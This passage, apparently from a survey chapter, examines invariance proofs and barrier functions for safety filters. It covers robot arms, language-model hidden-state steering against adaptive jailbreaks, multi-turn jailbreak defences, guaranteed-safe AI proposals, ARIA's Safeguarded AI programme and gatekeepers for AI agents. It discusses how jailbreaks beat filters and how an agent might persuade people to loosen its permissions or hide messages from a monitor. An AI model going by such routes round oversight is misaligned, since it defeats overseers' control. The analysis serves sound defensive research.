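One reason is that the classifier's output jumps from clearly positive to clearly negative at the edge of the failure set and hardly changes elsewhere. The value function takes the same shape, so it gives nearly the same score to a slightly risky action and a safe one until shortly before the failure. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove that the value function is at most a constant times as steep as the classifier, if neighbouring states do not move apart too quickly under the dynamics. The theorem shows that a smooth classifier is sufficient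 for a smooth barrier. They conclude that it is also necessary, which the theorem does not show but their experiments support.

The other reason is that reinforcement learning collects training data mostly from the actions of the safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. The filter then has to evaluate actions close to those of the task policy, but the value function was trained on few examples of them.

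To fix the first problem, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues penalize steep gradients between safe and failed examples, using the same yes-or-no labels. For the second, they draw half of the training trajectories from the task policy. The filter then samples up to 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds and, among those that keep the value from falling too fast, picks the one closest to the task policy's choice. It searches this way because the constraint is no longer linear in the action, which rules out the quadratic program from earlier sections.

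They repeated the bag experiment with 60 runs per filter, from three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the new training improved usefulness but not measured safety. The mixed data mattered for safety in a separate test where the arm repeated a dangerous lift. The barrier filter trained without that data let the sweets spill in 20 percent of trials. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues state that the learned components rule out formal guarantees.

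### World models that predict wrongly

A filter trained inside a world model inherits the model's mistakes. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that travels 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it did in the training data. Filters from earlier work, including two designed to detect such problems, let the car crash.

The first of these two trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. None of the networks had training data from the slippery zone, so they all made the same wrong prediction. The second compares the value function with the target used to train it. Both numbers come from the same faulty model, and their difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

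Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. They calculate a radius from recent prediction errors, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius of the prediction. The filter therefore intervenes earlier as the errors grow.

In 480 hardware runs, a robot arm replayed recorded attempts to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When images reached the world model ten frames late (about two thirds of a second), the new filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best earlier one. In simulation, the new filter left more tasks unfinished when the world model was wrong, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

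The method's theorem gives only a modest guarantee. With the settings of the hardware experiment, there is at least a 75 percent probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius in no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, or about 51 percent for a 20-second run. The steps where the radius is too small could all come just as the tomato starts to slide. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal accordingly state that they have no formal safety guarantee. The comparison can also detect only errors that appear in the encoder's output, and only after the robot has acted.

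### Steering the hidden states of a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which depends on the user's request and the answer so far. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) treats the hidden state z at layer 20 as the state of a dynamical system and each new token as a time step.

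The barriers learn from answers labelled safe or unsafe as a whole. Every token gets the label of its answer, so a harmless opening sentence counts as unsafe if the answer later becomes harmful. Training uses one or more networks b₁, …, b_K. At a safe hidden state, it penalizes any negative b_k. At an unsafe hidden state, it applies a penalty unless at least one b_k is below −ε, where ε is a small margin.

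These are the sign conditions of a barrier certificate. The training loss contains no condition on how z moves. Tran and colleagues impose that condition during generation, using the local model dz/dt = u, in which the correction u can move the hidden state in any direction at any speed. For a single barrier b, the method solves

minimize ‖u − (z_t − z_{t−1})‖² subject to ∇b(z_t)·u + αb(z_t) ≥ 0

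and replaces z_t with z_{t−1} + u. The solution has a simple formula, which adds just enough of the gradient of b to the original movement to satisfy the constraint. Computing it takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method, which uses linear boundaries and runs an optimizer at each token.

Suppose b is linear with a gradient of length 1, and α = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments. If b was −0.4 at the previous token and is −0.5 now, the original movement lowered b by 0.1, but the constraint requires b to rise by at least 0.005. The corrected state has b = −0.395, which is still outside the safe set. At this rate, a violation takes about 69 tokens to halve. The correction works better on a hidden state that was safe at the previous token, because it cancels the movement towards the boundary.

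A smooth formula combines several barriers into one function B that is never larger than the smallest of them, so all of them are satisfied whenever B ≥ 0. *BarrierSteer* proves that the correction meets the barrier condition for B and makes B's safe set locally invariant under the assumed dynamics. The condition is easy to meet with those dynamics because the input has no limits.

A real transformer language model does not follow dz/dt = u. It computes the layer-20 state of the next token from the tokens so far and the states in lower layers, which a correction at layer 20 leaves unchanged. The correction can affect the next layer-20 state only by changing which token the model picks. A proof by induction over the whole answer would need each step to start from the previous step's corrected state, and here it does not. Tran and colleagues use the equation for one step at a time and do not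 claim that it describes a whole answer. They also state that their guarantees depend on the barriers capturing the intended safety property, and that the guarantees apply to hidden states, with no worst-case guarantee for the text. An earlier version of *BarrierSteer* had called for "rigorous theoretical guarantees" in its abstract.

### What the steering achieves

The main experiment measured how often adversarial prompts got harmful answers from four small models released in 2023 and 2024. It included a fixed test, with prompts prepared in advance, and an adaptive test, with prompts optimized against the defended model.

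| Model | Fixed test, before → after | Adaptive test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

The prompts in the fixed test asked for harmful content absent from the training data, but they came from the same nine attack methods. The adaptive test is closer to what a proof would have to cover, since a proof holds for every input, including any an opponent chooses. For Gemma, the result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

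A second experiment on Qwen2-1.5B trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm and tested them on 1,120 new prompts.

| Steering | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 22.77% |
| One barrier (average over the 14) | 4.74% |
| All 14, linear probes | 2.89% |
| All 14, neural barriers | 0.86% |

The model gave about 255 harmful answers without steering, 32 with linear probes and 10 with neural barriers. Linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, therefore account for most of the improvement. An automated classifier scored the answers, and Tran and colleagues also list it as a source of training labels. If it misses a kind of harm, the barriers might not learn to block that harm, and the reported rates might not include it.

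Strengthening the steering by raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced Qwen's failures in the adaptive test to 2.7 percent, but the model then refused 77 percent of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 28 percent without steering. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 56 to 38 percent. Tran and colleagues report that their default setting preserves the models' abilities, which is roughly true for three of the models, but Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent. It was equally low with α ten times smaller, so the strength of the steering does not explain the loss.

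### A barrier on the conversation

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) work with whole conversations, treating each exchange between user and model as one time step. They address conversations that can drift towards harmful content even though each message looks acceptable by itself. A trained network models how the state of the dialogue changes, and a neural barrier function detects and filters out messages that would lead to harm. In the code reproduced on AlphaNeural's *NBF LLM* page, the barrier network takes the state and the input, each a list of 768 numbers.

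A robot's controller chooses the system's input, but with the filter, the user chooses it and may be trying to leave the safe set. If blocking a message leaves the conversation unchanged, blocking is always an available fallback, like braking in the cruise control example. An invariance proof would then have to show that every message the filter lets through leads to another safe state.

Hu and colleagues describe the result as invariant safety at each turn. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) independently tested the barrier as a comparison for their own defence. It reduced a Llama model's average failure rate from 74.9 to 50.6 percent, with large differences between test sets. If the set were invariant and excluded all harmful answers, the rate would have been zero. So at least one premise failed in these tests, whether the learned dynamics, the learned boundary or the condition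 on the messages.

### Which premises hold

The next table compares these systems with the premises of an invariance proof.

| System | State | Dynamics | Unsafe set | Condition at every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars (Lutkus and colleagues) | Known | Known, with a bounded error | Formula | Proved |
| Cart-pole (Lutkus and colleagues) | Known | Trained, error estimated on a grid | None, only stability | Estimated on a grid |
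| Latent safety filters for robots | Encoded from images | Trained, no bound on the error | Trained classifier | Not verified |
| Error-adaptive filter (Cao and Bansal) | Encoded from images | Trained, recent errors measured | Trained classifier | Not verified |
| *BarrierSteer* | Computed exactly | Assumed to follow any correction | Trained classifier | Holds only for the assumed dynamics |
| Dialogue barrier (Hu and colleagues) | Encoded from the conversation | Trained | Trained boundary | Failures in independent tests |

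Language models have an advantage over robots here because every hidden state can be read exactly and the true dynamics are a program that anyone with the weights can run. A verifier could in principle examine that program, but even Qwen2-1.5B has about 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest controllers in the earlier sections had two layers of 1,024 neurons. Defining the unsafe set is a harder problem than model size. Nobody has a formula for harmful text, so a verifier could only check the hidden states against another trained classifier.

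For the camera and language systems, "barrier" therefore describes how a filter uses a trained function and does not imply that anything has been proved about that function. A positive value is a prediction based on training data, and it can be wrong in untested states.

The evidence for such a filter is a failure rate, and even a low failure rate adds up to a high risk over many uses. In the bag experiment, the barrier filter had no spills in 60 runs. A filter that spills in 4 percent of runs would still have about a 9 percent chance of no spills in 60 runs, and it would more likely than not spill at least once within 17.

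## Invariance proofs in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs, not failure rates, for the most powerful AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, because testers can always miss a failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. The proposed guarantee has three components:

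- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or computes a guaranteed limit on the probability that it does not.

For the car in front of the wall, the world model is the pair of equations for distance and speed, and the specification is d ≥ 0. The function h = d − v²/(2b) is the certificate that a verifier would check. If the world model is random and the specification tolerates a small probability of harm, a supermartingale could replace h as the certificate.

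Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. The car's formula would reach level 10, and a neural barrier that a program has checked box by box would reach level 9. They also grade world models, from 0 to 5. The latent models in the last section's robot filters would be at level 1, which covers trained black-box simulators.

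### Harm after the proof ends

The framework allows guarantees with a time limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down or switch to a safe mode. Shorter periods make verification easier, but the proof then does not cover harm that comes later.

Suppose an AI system plans a factory's discharges into a clean lake. The lake loses 10 percent of its pollutant each year, and the limit is 10 tonnes. If the factory discharges 1.5 tonnes a year, the lake holds 9.8 tonnes after ten years, so a proof covering only those ten years would correctly show that the plan stays within the limit. In the eleventh year the total passes 10 tonnes, and it keeps rising towards 15.

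The plan fails an invariance check at once, because a lake with 10 tonnes would hold 0.9 × 10 + 1.5 = 10.5 tonnes a year later. A plan to discharge 1 tonne a year passes, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. The lake then stays within the limit for as long as the factory follows the plan.

Repeated proofs over limited periods can replace a single proof without a time limit only if each one also shows that the safe mode will still work when its period ends. For example, a car 11 m from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s can coast for one second without hitting it, but no brakes could then stop the car in the remaining metre. If each proof includes this check of the safe mode, induction over the periods gives a guarantee without a time limit. A period can be as short as one action if a monitor checks before each action that a backup controller could still recover afterwards.

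Neither kind of proof covers harm that the specification omits, such as damage from a second chemical that nobody listed. A capable AI system makes such gaps more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm can track real harm in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the stand-in.

### How long the model has to stay right

The invariance proof for the lake uses a loss of 10 percent for every future year. If a drier climate halves the loss to 5 percent, a discharge of 1 tonne a year eventually brings the amount in the lake to 20 tonnes.

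According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system meets the specification.

| Steps | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.37 |

At one step per second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes and a million take under 12 days. For any fixed ε above zero, the bound tends to zero as the number of steps n grows, so it cannot support a guarantee without a time limit.

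The formula also holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. If ε limits only the unconditional chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed confidence after n steps is 1 − nε, which reaches zero at 1,000 steps for ε = 0.001.

These are lower bounds, and an error in the model need not cause harm. As the section on model mismatch showed, a controller that corrects deviations can keep errors of limited size from accumulating. Confidence also need not decay if the doubt concerns a single fixed fact. If engineers are 99.9 percent sure that a car's brakes will always deliver 5 m/s², they can be just as sure of the proof with no time limit. Confidence decays when every step brings a new chance of error, because parts wear out, operators replace software and people change their habits. It then approaches zero unless the risk per step shrinks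 so fast that its sum over all future steps is finite.

The most ambitious world models in the framework would follow from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to include the condition that the system never leaves the domain where those laws are accurate. This is an invariance condition, and the same induction can prove it. Let D be the set of states where the model is accurate, and let S be a safe subset of D that the model predicts the system will never leave. A real system in S behaves as the model predicts, so its next state is also in S, where the model is still accurate.

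For fundamental physics, D covers nearly every situation an engineer will encounter. D is much smaller for a model of traffic or a market, and the AI system may push the world out of it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

They therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup system ready to take over. For a self-driving car, the backup would have a smaller specification and rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. A monitor can detect an error only after the world has diverged from the model's prediction, so the backup has to be safe starting from whatever state the system has reached by then.

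### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics of the framework doubt that anyone can adequately model the dangers that motivate it. Existing practice supports their doubt. Engineers used formal verification on a computer that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars, but the proof covered the computer's logic and not the landing. No manufacturer offers a proof that a self-driving car cannot crash, though such a proof would be very valuable commercially.

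The most serious threats involve bodies and minds, which are harder to model than cars. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine must refuse every sequence that could harm people. Predicting the harm exactly might require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal genome, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs starting data, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain fills 1.4 petabytes. To predict the harm from misleading text, a modeller would have to know who will read it and what they will do next.

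The critics don't expect AI to close this gap in time. AI speeds up the search for proofs, but human experts have worked on the models for decades, and an AI able to finish that work might already pose the danger the proofs are meant to prevent. Even with a valid proof, the recipient would have to keep inspecting the machine in use to confirm that the proof describes it.

Defenders reply that the model in a safety proof must be sound but can be far from exact. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to describe people by a set of possible behaviours and to require safety for every one of them. The proof for highway driving did this for the car in front by allowing it to brake at any moment. The same approach could make the DNA problem easier. One could check whether any protein of the virus can interact with proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in, instead of simulating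 a body. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The defenders accept that such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Dalrymple and colleagues add three arguments. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that weaker knowledge leads to a weaker guarantee. Second, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit. Some defenders recommend the approach only for areas where the science is well established, such as power grids, supply chains and software, and not for chatbots. Securing that infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do.

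The reply about soundness is correct, but a sound model has to include every route to harm. The test for viruses does not cover toxins. A virus that infects only animals can also mutate, so a proof without a time limit would have to cover all its descendants. Including them in the model leaves fewer actions that it can certify, perhaps none.

The argument from dangerous AI is weaker. A planner needs a model that works along one route, and it can correct the model on the way, but a safety proof requires a model that is right about every route the system might take. The critics therefore have the better case at present on biological weapons and the manipulation of people, though the defenders have the better case on software, because the program itself supplies most of the model.

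### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also founded a British research programme on these ideas, and it has since moved towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme, and its *Safeguarded AI* web page gives the budget as £59 million. In the programme thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

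The first change came in November 2025, when Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary models would soon have most of the necessary skills. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part went to software tools for modelling and proof.

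ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than open access to a general chatbot. They depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

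The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. More projects may follow, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing describes a rolling call that closes on 31 October 2026 and offers £2.5 to £3.5 million per team.

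The plans still include certificates. Ammann lists barrier functions, control barrier functions and supermartingales among the kinds of evidence the new tools should handle, and wants to store them with counterexamples from failed attempts. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists theoretical work on supermartingale certificates and on formal certification of AI agents.

Ammann expects neural certificates to take far less computation to check than to find, so that AI can do the searching while the checker stays small and trusted. This is true of short formulas and written proofs, but the checker for a neural certificate still has to cover every state, which can take hours even with eight variables.

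Software avoids much of this difficulty, as described in the section on large systems. Verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But the model can fail even for software, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

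AI-written proofs also shift the risk to what a proof checker cannot check. A checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it accepts a valid proof of the wrong specification. Ammann focuses human review on the specifications and assumptions, and concedes that how much AI can usefully help depends on how aligned and reliable the models are.

### What the state of an AI agent would be

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) makes a more general proposal to treat alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, as a control problem. It argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, and that control theory would make results easier to generalise and compare. The paper divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware through training and behaviour to government policy. Each layer has its own measurements and controls, and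 a failure in one can undermine the others.

Perrier illustrates the idea with a toy model of training. The state is the list of model weights w, and each step is

w₊ = w − u + ξ

where u is the optimizer's update and ξ is normally distributed noise. A safety score y = c·w + v, with a known vector c and measurement noise v, should stay close to a target. Control theory then supplies the best update for a given cost.

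Invariance cannot be proved for this model because its noise is unbounded and will eventually push the score past any fixed limit, as the gusts did to the machine in the wind. Perrier therefore prefers high-probability bounds to absolute guarantees for systems like language models.

The choice of state is a more basic problem. The weights normally stop changing once training ends, so any set that contains them is trivially invariant. But the agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, its memory and the files and people it encounters. By the definition in the first section, these are part of the state if they help determine the future. The table compares three choices of what to include in the state.

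| State | Dynamics | Safe set | What the proof would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, as in Perrier's example | Training updates with noise | Safety score within a limit | Responses to new situations after training |
| Files, permissions and network connections | Rules of the operating system, with any output from the agent allowed | Agent has no access to forbidden files or networks | Hardware faults; what people do with permitted outputs |
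| The wider world, including people | Known only for some domains | A formal definition of harm, which nobody has in general | Whatever the model or the definition omits |

The hidden states of a language model are another candidate, but they have the problems described in the last section. Files and permissions look the most promising, because the proof needs no model of the agent. It allows for any output the agent might produce, and the gatekeeper blocks those that would break the invariant, much as the control envelope did for cruise control. If the invariant is that the agent cannot alter its monitor, the proof holds however intelligent the agent is, as long as the hardware and the people with access behave as modeled.

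That last assumption is hard to defend if the agent can write to people, because a persuasive message might lead a reader to change the permissions. If the model allows people to do anything in response, no useful set is invariant. Some defenders of the framework therefore suggest limiting a dangerous AI to problems with a provably unique correct answer, so that its only choice is whether to give that answer. This leaves no room for hidden messages, but it also rules out most of what people now use AI agents for.

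The gatekeeper also needs a safe action for when it blocks everything the agent proposes. If the agent writes code, rejecting the code is enough. But if the agent balances a power grid, doing nothing may cause a blackout, so a backup controller with its own invariance proof has to take over.
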